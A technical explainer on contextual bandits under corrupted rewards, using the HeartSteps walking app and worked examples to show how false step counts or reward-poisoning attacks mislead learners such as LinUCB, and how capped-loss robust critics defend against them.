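# Corruption-robust contextual bandits: how bad reward data degrades learning and which defences work

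## Contextual bandits and the ways reward data goes wrong

In a contextual bandit problem, a learner makes a choice in each of T rounds. It sees some facts about the situation (the context), picks one of K actions and receives a number (the reward) for that action, but never finds out what reward the other actions would have given. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler in front of a row of machines learns about each one only by playing it. Web publishers use contextual bandits to pick headlines and advertisements, and health researchers use them to decide when a phone should nudge its owner. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, tested one on records of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, and it drew 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored the context.

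Standard contextual bandits treat every reward as accurate, but some rewards are false. For example, a wristband may miss a walk, a bored respondent may tap answers at random, or malware may click on an advertisement. A corruption-robust bandit still chooses well, within stated limits, when part of its reward data is false.

### One round of a walking app

HeartSteps is a phone app that works with a Fitbit wristband and encourages people with raised blood pressure to move more. Five times a day it decides whether to suggest a walk. In the design from *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019), the context includes the person's location, the temperature, and the person's step counts for the last 30 minutes and the previous day. The two actions are sending a suggestion and staying silent. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. The app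 updates its estimates overnight and uses them to choose actions the next day.

Suppose the app sends a suggestion and the wearer then takes 900 steps. The message may have worked, or the wearer may have been about to walk to the bus anyway. The app cannot observe what the wearer would have done in that half-hour without the message, so it can only compare this round with similar rounds in which it sent nothing. It must therefore sometimes take the action that looks worse to learn whether it really is. Bandit researchers call this exploration, and they call taking the action that looks best exploitation.

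The bandit model also assumes that an action affects only the reward of its own round. This is a simplification for HeartSteps, because in the first trial suggestions had less effect the longer people stayed in the study. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes how the designers later added an estimate of an action's delayed effects to the reward. The examples below leave out that estimate and count only steps.

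### The linear model, the ridge estimate and optimism

Describe each action, in its context, by a list x of d numbers, its features. For "send" on a cold morning the list might hold a 1 for the message, the temperature and the recent step count. The linear reward model takes the average reward to be a weighted sum of these features, with the same unknown weights θ in every round:

rₜ = xₜᵀθ + ξₜ

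Here xₜ holds the features of the action the learner chose in round t, rₜ is the reward, and ξₜ is random noise with mean zero. Learning means estimating θ.

The usual tool is ridge regression, which picks the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty keeps the estimate from swinging wildly while data are scarce. The solution has a closed form, in which the sums run over past rounds and I is the identity matrix:

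Vₜ = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ  and  θ̂ₜ = Vₜ⁻¹ Σ xᵢrᵢ

With a single feature that always equals 1, Vₜ is the number of past rounds plus λ. Rewards of 600, 400 and 800 steps with λ = 1 then give an estimate of 1,800/4 = 450. This is below the average of 600 because the penalty shrinks the estimate towards zero.

The matrix Vₜ also measures how much the learner knows about an action. The confidence width of an action with features x is √(xᵀVₜ⁻¹x). In the single-feature case with λ = 1, the width is 0.5 after three rounds and 0.1 after ninety-nine. The formula uses only features, so a false reward shrinks the width exactly as much as a correct one.

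An optimistic learner combines the two quantities and takes the action with the highest xᵀθ̂ₜ + β√(xᵀVₜ⁻¹x). An action can score highest because its estimate is high or because the learner has hardly tried anything like it, and in the second case trying it shrinks the width. Li and colleagues' LinUCB works this way. So does OFUL, which uses the confidence sets from *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011). Several robust methods modify OFUL.

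The multiplier β must be large enough that, with high probability, the true weights lie within distance β of the estimate in the norm defined by Vₜ. Without corruption, a β of order σ√d is enough, up to logarithmic factors, where σ is the scale of the noise. The learner's regret, the total expected reward it loses over T rounds by not always taking the best action, then grows no faster than about d√T. This bound grows only tenfold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold, so the average loss per round approaches zero.

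All of this assumes that the noise, given everything that has happened so far, averages zero and is sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that extreme values are as rare as under a bell curve of scale σ. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) state this condition in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*.

### Critic and actor

An optimistic learner has no policy apart from its estimates. An actor-critic learner keeps the two separate: the critic estimates rewards, and the actor holds a rule for choosing. Lei, Tewari and Murphy (2017), in *An Actor-Critic Contextual Bandit Algorithm for Personalized Mobile Health Interventions*, worked out such a learner for the HeartSteps project. Their critic is the ridge regression above. They scale rewards to lie between −1 and 1 and cut the critic's predictions off at −2 and 2. Their actor sends a message in context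 s with probability

π(send | s) = exp(g(s)ᵀφ) / (1 + exp(g(s)ᵀφ))

where g(s) is a short list of context variables and φ holds the actor's own weights. After each round the actor looks back over all the contexts so far and asks which φ would have earned the highest average reward, going by the critic's predictions. From that average it subtracts a penalty proportional to the average of (g(s)ᵀφ)², which pulls the probabilities towards one half.

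Lei and colleagues had practical reasons for this arrangement. People get used to messages that arrive predictably and start to ignore them, so some randomness is useful in itself. A behavioural scientist can also interpret the weights φ. If the weight on GPS location is indistinguishable from zero, the app can stop tracking location to save battery.

A false step count affects the actor only through the critic. It shifts the critic's weights, and the actor then adjusts the policy to the critic's wrong predictions. The deployed version of HeartSteps had a similar problem. It used Thompson sampling, which sends a message with the probability, under the current model, that sending helps, as Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*. That model also learned from the recorded steps, so false counts could distort its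 estates of whether sending helps.

### Three kinds of bad reward

A stray outlier is a reading that has little to do with the action. *Robust Actor-Critic Contextual Bandit for Mobile Health (mHealth) Interventions* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2018), which tests its remedy on HeartSteps data, lists the usual sources: wearables that record badly under some conditions, places without a mobile network, and users who fill in questionnaires at random out of annoyance. The critic in Lei and colleagues' method assumes that errors in all rounds come from one distribution centred on zero, but a count of zero from a band lying on a bedside table does not come from that distribution. Such errors also do not reliably cancel out. *More than just noise*, a study of survey data, treats careless answering as a source of systematic distortion.

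Heavy-tailed noise averages zero and every reading is genuine, but extreme values turn up far more often than a bell curve allows, so the sub-Gaussian assumption fails. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) assumes only that the average of |ξₜ| raised to some power 1 + ε is finite, with ε between 0 and 1. The noise has finite variance when ε = 1, but its variance may be infinite when ε is smaller.

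Step counts do not quite fit this definition, since a person can take only so many steps in half an hour, but they come close enough to cause the same trouble. Xu and colleagues found that hourly counts are mostly zero with a long right tail, because a single walk can add thousands of steps. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* that standard algorithms assume rewards in a fixed range, and that their regret grows with the width of that range even where the typical spread is much smaller. The logarithm in HeartSteps helps with high counts, turning 300 and 3,000 steps into 5.7 and 8.0, but it makes errors at low counts worse. If the band records 5 steps of a 3,000-step walk, the error on the log scale is 6.4, which is more than the whole reward for a 300-step walk.

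In adversarial corruption somebody changes the reward on purpose, and may know the learner's history and its choice in the current round. He and colleagues and Tani and Futami write this as an added term:

rₜ = xₜᵀθ + ξₜ + cₜ

The adversary may set cₜ after seeing the available actions, the chosen action and the uncorrupted reward. Even the assumption that errors average zero given the past then fails, because the error can depend on what the learner just did.

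A guarantee against an adversary of this kind also covers a faulty sensor that does the same total damage. But some extreme rewards are genuine, and discarding them can lead the learner to the wrong action. Suppose sending a suggestion leads to a 3,000-step walk one time in ten and to no steps otherwise, while sending nothing yields a steady 200 steps. Sending is better, averaging 300 steps against 200, but a learner that discards the 3,000s as faults will estimate that sending yields no steps.

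### Ten rounds, three measures

Theorists measure corruption in three main ways. The corruption level C is the sum over all rounds of |cₜ|, the size of the change to the reward of the action taken. The worst-case level C∞ instead adds up each round's largest planned change to the reward of any action. This definition also covers an adversary who acts after seeing the choice. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) explain in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* that such an adversary behaves just like one who fixed a change for every action beforehand and then applied the one for the action taken. The contamination rate η is the share of rounds with a false reward, whatever the size of the change.

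In the table, someone wants the app to stop sending messages, so they plan to lower the count after a message and raise it when the app sends none.

| Round | Action taken | True steps | Planned change if "send" | Planned change if "silent" | Steps the learner sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | send | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| 2 | silent | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| 3 | send | 700 | −700 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | silent | 300 | −500 | 0 | 300 |
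| 5 | send | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 6 | silent | 200 | 0 | +1,800 | 2,000 |
| 7 | send | 800 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| 8 | send | 600 | −100 | +400 | 500 |
| 9 | silent | 400 | −600 | 0 | 400 |
| 10 | send | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Changes reached the learner in rounds 3, 6 and 8, so η is 30% and C is 700 + 1,800 + 100 = 2,600 steps. C∞ also includes rounds 4 and 9, where the adversary planned changes only to actions the learner didn't take, and it counts round 8 as 400 instead of 100. This gives 700 + 500 + 1,800 + 400 + 600 = 4,000 steps. C can never exceed C∞, and the gap between them matters for learners that randomise their actions.

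The measures can rank corrupted datasets differently. If the change in round 6 were ten times as large, 18,000 steps instead of 1,800, C would rise to 18,800 while η stayed at 30%. A band that misses 50 steps in every round, whichever action the app takes, gives η = 100% but C = 500. A guarantee in terms of C therefore suits many small errors, and one in terms of η suits a few errors of any size. The learner can't calculate any of the three measures from its own log, which contains only the last column.

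Papers also define corruption differently. In *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020) assume that each round is corrupted with probability η, so the adversary chooses the false value but not the round. In *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, Niss and Tewari (2019) let the adversary choose the round, but cap the false share of each action's rewards at every point in time. This cap is strict early on, when an action has few rewards. After round 3 in the table, the app has sent two messages and one of the two rewards is false, so the cap would have to be at least 50%. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) uses C for the number of corrupted rounds, which would be 3 here. For clicks, where the reward is 0 or 1, this number equals the sum of the changes.

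### Why regret counts true rewards

The ten true counts add up to 5,000 steps, but the counts the learner received add up to 6,000. Suppose that the best policy, sending every time, would have brought 5,900. The app then fell 900 steps short of that policy, although the counts it received make it look 100 steps better.

Niss and Tewari reject the second kind of accounting for this reason. A regret that sets true rewards on one side against observed ones on the other can turn negative, and if the adversary may add any amount it can be as low as the adversary likes, however badly the learner chooses. Robust-bandit papers therefore use clean regret, which compares the true average reward of the best action with that of the action taken:

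Reg(T) = Σₜ (maxₓ xᵀθ − xₜᵀθ)

where the maximum runs over the actions available in round t. Neither the noise nor the corruption appears in the formula. They hurt the learner only by making it choose worse. Clean regret is for this reason a quantity for proofs and simulations. In the field nobody knows θ.

### How common bad rewards are

The best-studied source of bad reward data is people who answer without reading. Niss and Tewari had education experiments in mind, where the reward may be a rating from an online volunteer. They cite estimates that 2 to 30% of paid participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk give low-quality responses even after screening for fraud, and that 1 to 30% of survey answers are careless, most typically 8 to 12%. Later work has not narrowed the range. Brühlmann, Memeti and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding*,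 give 3% to almost 50% for online surveys. In their own experiment with 812 people, a warning alone did not reduce carelessness.

Much of the spread comes from how researchers define carelessness. *Variability and stability of autistic traits in the general population* flagged 508 of 2,840 online participants (17.9%) and 94 of 588 laboratory participants (16%). But it flagged anyone more than two standard deviations from the average on any of four indices, a rule that will flag some people in almost any sample. The closest match to a phone app is *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students*, which examined 33,626 sets of answers to prompts on students' phones. Only 0.13% took a second or less per question. Sets in which the answers hardly varied made up 0.7%, 1.2% or 10.1%, depending on the cut-off.

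Per-person rates are also hard to convert into η. HeartSteps, for example, ran a separate learner for each participant, so if 18% of its users were careless, most learners would have clean data and a few would have almost nothing but noise.

Niss and Tewari describe how click fraud happens but don't say how common it is. Some people click on advertisements at random to hide their interests, and malware clicks on them to make one company's product look popular. False clicks are hard to count because each one gives a reward of 1, just like a real click.

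Wearables mostly undercount steps. *Keeping Pace with Wearables* cites one review that put the Fitbit Charge 2's average absolute error at 12%, and another that found Fitbits undercounted by 9%, with a median error of 3%. Newer devices do better at ordinary speeds. In the treadmill test in *Validation of an Open-Source Smartwatch for Continuous Monitoring of Physical Activity*, the Charge 5 was off by 4.5% on average, while the open-source watch was off by 56% at two miles an hour.

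A steady 9% shortfall in recorded steps does little harm to a learner, because it shrinks the rewards of both actions in proportion and doesn't change their order. Errors at slow walking speeds can do more harm. *Wearable technology for mobility measurement in orthopedics and traumatology* reports that the Fitbit Charge 3's typical shortfall at slow speed was 100%, and in *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring* one Fitbit model recorded no steps at all at 0.3 to 0.5 metres per second. The HeartSteps project had people recovering from heart trouble in mind. If these patients follow the advice and go for a slow walk, the app may record failures in exactly the rounds where the message worked.

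People also take the band off. In *Using Wear Time for the Analysis of Consumer-Grade Wearables' Data*, between 7 and 17% of members in five groups had no day with enough wear time for a valid daily count, though they had worn the device long enough to measure their walking heart rate.

The system around the sensor can also fail. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) examines records from the second and third HeartSteps trials for a companion feature that decided every five minutes whether to interrupt long sitting. Server errors between February and April 2020 wiped out the step counts for 272,592 of 1,629,504 decision times, or 16.7%. Of 94 participants, 9 had a wristband display that had not been set up correctly and 3 had no Fitbit data at all.

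Software that fills in missing data can introduce false data. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, report that in one HeartSteps deployment, step counts reached the server too late for some decisions, so the algorithm used imputed values. The system did not log those values and overwrote them when the real counts arrived, so researchers could not later reconstruct the data the algorithm had used for those decisions.

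## How a few bad rewards mislead the learner

A false reward affects the learner's choices through the ridge estimate, and a short calculation shows how much of the estimate's error it causes. Write each past reward as xᵢᵀθ + ξᵢ + cᵢ, with cᵢ = 0 in honest rounds, and put it into the formula for the estimate:

θ̂ₜ = Vₜ⁻¹ Σ xᵢ(xᵢᵀθ + ξᵢ + cᵢ)

Since Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ equals Vₜ − λI, the part with θ comes to θ − λVₜ⁻¹θ. Subtracting the true weights leaves the error:

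θ̂ₜ − θ = −λVₜ⁻¹θ + Vₜ⁻¹ Σ xᵢξᵢ + Vₜ⁻¹ Σ xᵢcᵢ

The term −λVₜ⁻¹θ comes from the penalty and fades as data accumulate. The sum over ξᵢ comes from noise, whose errors average zero and largely cancel. The sum over cᵢ comes from corruption, and only the corrupted rounds contribute to it. Corruptions need not cancel, because a faulty band tends to err in one direction and an adversary can choose the direction.

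He et al. use this split to explain why the usual multiplier β fails. Measured in the norm defined by Vₜ, the noise part stays within order σ√d with high probability, but the corruption part can be as large as order C. Adding C to β would account for the corruption, but the learner would then explore far more than it needs to, and its regret would gain a term of order C√T, about C times the regret without corruption.

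The confidence width does not depend on rewards, so the learner can become more certain even as corruption makes its estimate worse. Suppose a problem has a single feature equal to 1 and λ = 1, and a sensor reads every reward 0.3 too low. The corruption part of the error goes from −0.27 after nine rounds to −0.297 after ninety-nine, while the width falls from 0.316 to 0.1.

### Five rewards for each of two actions

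Suppose a learner chooses between two actions, with no context and a separate weight for each. Action A has a true mean of 0.5 and has returned 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and −4.5, where the last reward should have been 0.5. Action B has a true mean of 0.3 and has returned 0.3 five times. With λ = 1, each action's estimate is the sum of its rewards divided by 6, and each width is 1/√6.

| | A, with the false reward | A, had it been 0.5 | B |
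|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | −2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Estimate | −0.417 | 0.417 | 0.25 |
| Confidence width | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Score with β = 1 | −0.008 | 0.825 | 0.658 |

A's estimate is 0.917 too low. The false reward lowers it by 0.833 and the penalty by 0.083. The noise in A's rewards happens to sum to zero.

With uncorrupted data, an optimistic learner would choose A next. With the false reward, it chooses B and keeps choosing it. Each try shrinks B's width, but B's score never drops below 0.3 while its rewards stay at 0.3. A's score stays at −0.008 because nothing about A changes. The learner therefore loses 0.2 in every later round, so a single corruption of size 5 leads to a loss of 200 over the next thousand rounds.

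Before the false reward arrived, A's estimate was 0.4 with a width of 0.447, so the learner's range for A ran from −0.047 to 0.847 and included the true value. Afterwards the range was narrower, from −0.825 to −0.008, and excluded the true value by a wide margin.

### What a growing β changes

Many learners let β grow slowly with time so that they never abandon an action permanently. Suppose β = √(ln t) in round t. The learner chooses B in rounds 11 to 138 and returns to A in round 139. A gives a reward of 0.5, its score rises, and from then on the learner mostly chooses A. The false reward has reduced the learner's total reward by about 26.

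A larger error makes the wait much longer. If the false reward had been −9.5, a change of 10 instead of 5, the learner would have returned to A after about 1.9 million rounds and lost about 380,000. Before the learner chooses A again, β must make up the gap between the two estimates, and since β² grows only as ln t, the wait grows exponentially with the square of that gap.

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, prove a general version of this result for UCB (upper confidence bound), the optimistic rule for bandits without contexts. Suppose false data have pushed an action's average reward below a rival's by more than an allowance for noise, and let δ be the excess divided by three times the noise scale. With high probability, UCB then does not choose the action until at least round exp(Nδ²), where N is the number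 of rewards recorded for that action. The wait grows with N because more records narrow the action's confidence width.

*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) and *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2021) study versions of LinUCB in which each action has its own β, which grows with the number of times the learner has tried that action, not with time. Once the learner abandons an action, that action's β stops growing. The learner can then return to the action only in a context unlike those in which it tried the action before, where the action's width is larger.

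### Why the learner does not collect the data that would correct it

An ordinary regression would recover from the same mistake. With 21 more uncorrupted rewards for each action, it would estimate 0.296 for A and 0.289 for B, which is the right order. Regression data arrive regardless of the current estimate. A bandit uses its estimate to decide which data to collect, so an error that makes a good action look bad also stops it from collecting the rewards that would correct the error. In the example, trying A would also have increased the learner's reward.

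Errors that raise a worse action's rewards mostly correct themselves. Suppose A's rewards were all correct and one of B's five had been 5.3 instead of 0.3. With β = 1 the learner would favour B for a while, but each try would add a correct reward of 0.3 and dilute the false one. B's score would fall below A's for good after fewer than 60 further tries, and the total loss would stay under 12. With an equally large error that lowers A's rewards, the learner loses 0.2 in every round for as long as it runs.

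Corrupted rewards do the most harm early in learning. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, point out that standard learners base most of their decisions on a few observations from an initial phase. One such learner tries all actions in turn and permanently drops an action when its confidence interval lies wholly below another's. An adversary that corrupts on the order of log T early rounds can make this learner drop the best action.

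Bad luck alone can have the same effect. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies learners tuned to minimize average regret in bandits without contexts. The probability that such a learner's regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x. Large regret most likely arises when the best action happens to give low rewards in its first few tries and the learner then seldom returns to it, a failure that false rewards can also cause. If a designer increases exploration by a factor of 1 + b, the probability falls roughly as 1/x^(1+b), but average regret rises.

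### How the error reaches other contexts and other actions

When the learner predicts rewards from features, a false reward in one context also changes its predictions in others. Changing the reward by cᵢ in a round with features xᵢ moves the predicted reward at any other features x by xᵀVₜ⁻¹xᵢ·cᵢ.

Suppose the walking app predicts the result of a message from a constant and the temperature, coded −1 for cold, 0 for mild and 1 for warm. It has sent three messages in each weather, so with λ = 1, Vₜ has 10 and 7 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. On one of the cold days, the band records 5 steps of a 3,000-step walk, an error of −6.4 on the log scale. This lowers the prediction for cold days by 1.55 and the prediction for mild days by 0.64, although every mild-day record is correct. The prediction for warm days rises by 0.27 because the error also tilts the fitted line.

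Whether the error also spreads between actions depends on whether they share weights. If each action has its own weights, a false reward distorts only the estimate for the action that received it, but if all actions share one set, it can shift the estimates for all of them (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021, *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*).

Shared weights can also protect the learner. In an example from Wang and colleagues, three actions have features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and the true weights are (1, 1), so the actions are worth 1, 3 and 1. Suppose an adversary whose total corruption grows more slowly than T wants LinUCB to choose the first action in nearly every round. The learner would then see many true rewards for that action and correctly estimate the second weight as about 1. The predictions for the other two actions add up to four times that estimate, so at least one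 would be about 2 or more. LinUCB would prefer that action to the first, and the attack would fail.

The protection covers only that target. Wang and colleagues give an exact test, based on the geometry of the features, for whether an adversary can steer a learner to a given action with little corruption. By this test, the adversary can still steer the learner to the third action, which is also worth only 1.

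### How the actor inherits the error

The actor in Lei and colleagues' design uses only the critic's predictions, so it cannot detect when one is wrong.

In the five-reward example with a penalty of 0.05φ² on the actor's weight φ, honest rewards would lead the critic to put A ahead of B by 0.167 and the actor to choose A with 60% probability. With the false reward, the critic puts A behind B by 0.667, and the probability drops to 23%.

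But the actor still tries A about once in four rounds and gets an uncorrupted reward each time. After 22 of these rewards, A's estimate is above B's again, which takes at most about a hundred rounds on average. An optimistic learner with β = 1 never gets these rewards. A stronger penalty speeds up recovery but makes the actor choose the worse option more often when all the data are uncorrupted.

Randomised choice creates its own weakness if the critic uses importance weighting, which divides each reward by the probability of choosing the action that earned it. This corrects for the learner sampling some actions rarely, but dividing by a small probability also magnifies any corruption in the reward, as Di and Gu (2026) explain in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. If the learner chooses an action with a probability of 2%, one unit of corruption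 in its reward counts as 50.

Dividing a reward by its action's probability multiplies any corruption by fifty if the action has a one in fifty chance of being drawn. An adversary who must plan the changes before the draw gains nothing from this on average, because the action is drawn only one time in fifty. An adversary who sees the draw first can use the whole budget on rounds with rare actions. This is one reason the gap between C and C∞ matters for learners that randomise. The ridge critic of Lei and colleagues avoids the problem because it does not divide by probabilities.

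### How little corruption it takes to control a learner

An adversary may want to steer the learner toward a particular action, as when a seller wants a recommender to show one product to everybody. Garcelon and colleagues proved that an adversary who can alter rewards can make LinUCB choose a preselected action in all but a vanishing share of T rounds. The total change to the rewards grows only logarithmically with T, though their explicit bound for LinUCB contains the square of log T. Against any other learner whose regret grows more slowly than T, the total change also grows more slowly than T. The total grows slowly because a good learner soon stops choosing actions that look bad. It then collects little data that could correct its estimates of those actions, and the adversary has few of their rewards left to falsify.

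The team tested four learners on simulated problems, joke ratings from the Jester dataset and film ratings from MovieLens. They ran each learner for a million rounds on each of 40 problems, with two kinds of altered rewards. The learners were LinUCB, linear Thompson sampling, ε-greedy (which usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward and otherwise picks one at random) and Exp4, which learns whose advice to follow among a group of experts. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which each learner chose the adversary's preferred action. Where it gives a range, the range covers the results for both kinds of alteration.

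| Learner | Simulated, honest | Simulated, altered | Jester, honest | Jester, altered | MovieLens, honest | MovieLens, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 8.7 | 99.6 | 2.4 | 86.2–92.1 | 2.5 | 93.2–94.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.2 | 97.8–99.9 | 2.3 | 78.5–97.7 | 3.0 | 84.6–99.0 |
| ε-greedy | 11.1 | over 99.9 | 2.2 | over 99.9 | 0.3 | over 99.9 |
| Exp4 | 9.4 | 99.3–99.4 | 2.9 | 98.8–98.9 | 1.8 | 93.4–93.6 |

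Exp4 did no better than the others, although it is designed for rewards that an adversary chooses. Its guarantee is defined on the observed rewards, and under those the adversary's preferred action is the best. Thompson sampling was the most resistant, but it still chose that action in at least 78% of rounds.

These results assume an adversary who sees each context and choice and can change any reward before the learner receives it. Garcelon and colleagues concede that such access is hard to get, because systems usually protect the channels carrying this data with authentication and encryption. They also note that one of their two ways of altering rewards is hard to detect, since the altered rewards still fit the learner's assumptions about noise.

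Zeng, He and colleagues more recently studied a weaker adversary, who can't alter genuine feedback and can only add a limited number of fake records, such as reviews from invented users, with values inside the allowed range. They tested the attack on UCB with ten MovieLens films over a million rounds, with the least popular film as the target. UCB chose that film in 99.68% of rounds, but in only 0.02% when the same number of fake records with the same values arrived at random times.

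An adversary can mislead a bandit without having access to it while it runs. Companies often start a bandit on old logs to avoid learning from scratch. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that place fake records only in those logs and leave all later feedback genuine. In its MovieLens tests, the attack promoted a film that only 11 of 669 raters had liked, and UCB recommended that film in every round after launch, in every repetition. The number of fake records needed grows more slowly than T even for a target with almost no genuine appeal, and only as log T for one with moderate appeal.

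The same paper extends the result to Thompson sampling and ε-greedy. It assumes that the company has few honest records for each action and that the learner weights every record equally. A larger honest log makes the averages harder to shift but also shrinks the confidence widths, and the paper doesn't establish which effect is stronger.

### Why random errors usually do less harm

Most of the faults in the previous section, such as loose wristbands and careless answers, are untargeted. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) compares untargeted and targeted corruption for LinUCB on linear bandit problems. The table gives LinUCB's cumulative regret, which was 3.5 on uncorrupted rewards.

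| Contamination | Random corruption | Deliberate corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 | 7.6–10.6 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 15.8–21.3 |
| 40% | 5.2 | 34.8–49.4 |

Randomly corrupting 40% of rewards did less damage than deliberately corrupting 10%. Random errors affect good and bad actions alike, so they partly cancel out when the learner compares actions.

Small deliberate errors can also have mild effects if the adversary spreads them out. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) runs 20,000-round tests of learners that must also stay within resource budgets. In up to 1,000 rounds where one particular action was best, the adversary lowered that action's recorded reward by 0.2 and raised each of its two recorded costs by 0.1. The undefended learner's relative regret rose from 0.756% to 2.008%.

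These figures are averages over a few runs, which can miss rare but severe failures. The LinUCB comparison ran each setting ten times. If a stray error makes a learner abandon its best action in one run out of a hundred, ten runs will usually miss it, but a company running a separate learner for each of thousands of users will have dozens of such cases.

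## Capped losses and the robust actor-critic method

In ridge regression, each record pulls on the fit in proportion to its error, which is why one false reward of −4.5 outweighed four uncorrupted rewards in the five-reward example. A capped loss equals the squared error up to a threshold and stays constant above it, so a record whose error is above the threshold no longer pulls on the fit.

*Robust Contextual Bandit via the Capped-ℓ2 norm* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) uses a capped loss in the critic of Lei and colleagues' actor-critic learner. A year later, Zhu and colleagues added a convergence proof and a second test problem, and compared more learners.

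### The capped objective

The critic looks for the weights θ that minimise

Σ min{(rᵢ − xᵢᵀθ)², ε} + λ Σ θⱼ²

The first sum runs over the user's records, and the second is the usual ridge penalty. The threshold ε applies to the squared error, so with ε = 4 the critic treats any reward more than 2 away from its prediction as an outlier. A very large ε turns the formula back into ridge regression, while a very small ε excludes most of the data and makes the fit unstable.

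Capping the losses makes their sum non-convex, so, unlike ridge regression, it has no single best fit and no formula for one. The sum can have several local minima in θ, each corresponding to a different choice of which records to ignore.

### Refitting with weights of 0 and 1

Zhu's group handle this by splitting the problem in two. If the critic knew which records to ignore, it could fit the rest by ridge regression, and if it knew the fit, it could see which records to ignore. The algorithm alternates between the two:

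1. Give every record a weight uᵢ of 1 and fit by ridge regression.
2. Set uᵢ to 0 for every record whose squared error is ε or more, and to 1 for the others.
3. Refit with Vₜ = λI + Σ uᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ and θ̂ₜ = Vₜ⁻¹ Σ uᵢxᵢrᵢ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no weight changes.

A record that loses its weight in one pass can regain it in the next, if the new fit lies closer to it.

Action A in the five-reward example had a true mean of 0.5, and its first ridge estimate was −0.417. A threshold of 1.32, whose origin comes next, gives these weights:

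| Reward of A | Squared error at −0.417 | Weight | Squared error at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.03 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.01 |
| −4.5 | 16.67 | 0 | 24.01 |

The four remaining rewards sum to 2.0, and dividing by 4 + λ = 5 gives an estimate of 0.40. The new errors don't change any weight, so the algorithm stops after one refit. With five uncorrupted rewards, the estimate would have been 0.417. An optimistic learner with β = 1 now scores A at 0.85 and B at 0.66, so it keeps choosing A.

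### The boxplot threshold

The method depends on ε, and nobody running a health app knows in advance how large a false step count will be. Zhu's group take the threshold from the boxplot, the standard chart for showing how data spread. Its rule of thumb flags any value that lies above the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range, the distance between the first and third quartiles:

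ε = q₃ + 1.5 (q₃ − q₁)

They also allow a multiplier in front, which they normally leave at 1. Neither paper specifies which numbers the quartiles describe, but they are probably the squared errors of the first ridge fit, since the algorithm compares ε with squared errors. For action A these have quartiles of 0.84 and 1.03, which gives the 1.32 used above. In practice the critic would pool the records of both actions, which raises the threshold to 2.10, but the algorithm still drops the same reward.

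The rule adapts to the data and needs no guess about the share of bad records, but it discards more honest data than its boxplot origin suggests. The usual boxplot flags fewer than 1 in 100 values that follow a bell curve. Squared errors bunch near zero and have a long right tail, so when the errors themselves follow a bell curve, the rule cuts at about 1.78 standard deviations and drops roughly 7.6% of honest rewards. This does little harm while the errors are symmetric, because the critic loses as many high rewards as low ones.

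The critic can rank actions wrongly when honest rewards are lopsided. In the earlier example of the rare but genuine 3,000-step walk, with ten records of each action and λ = 1, the threshold on the squared error is about 185,000, which is an error of about 430 steps. The walk is 2,727 steps from the first fit, so the critic discards it and wrongly rates silence as the better action.

Sun, Mao and Zhou (2021), in *Adaptive Capped Least Squares*, analyse this bias for general regression. With a fixed threshold, the capped fit converges to the true weights only if the errors are symmetric. They therefore let the threshold grow with the number of records n, using √n / log log n in their tests. The bias then fades as n grows, and on clean data the fit becomes as precise as least squares.

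Letting the cap grow with the sample has a drawback if bad records keep arriving. In one simulation, the true slope was 5 and a tenth of the records carried errors of about 10. The best capped fit was near 5 with a small sample but moved to about 1 with a large one. The formula sets the cut-off at an error of about 11 for 400 records, so by then many of the outliers fell under the cap.

Mild errors cause trouble at any sample size. If the false reward for A had been 0.2 instead of −4.5, the first estimate would be 0.367 and the threshold on squared errors would be 0.043. Only the uncorrupted reward of 0.6 would have a squared error above that threshold, so the algorithm would drop it and keep the false 0.2. The final estimate would be 0.32, which is further from the truth than the plain ridge estimate.

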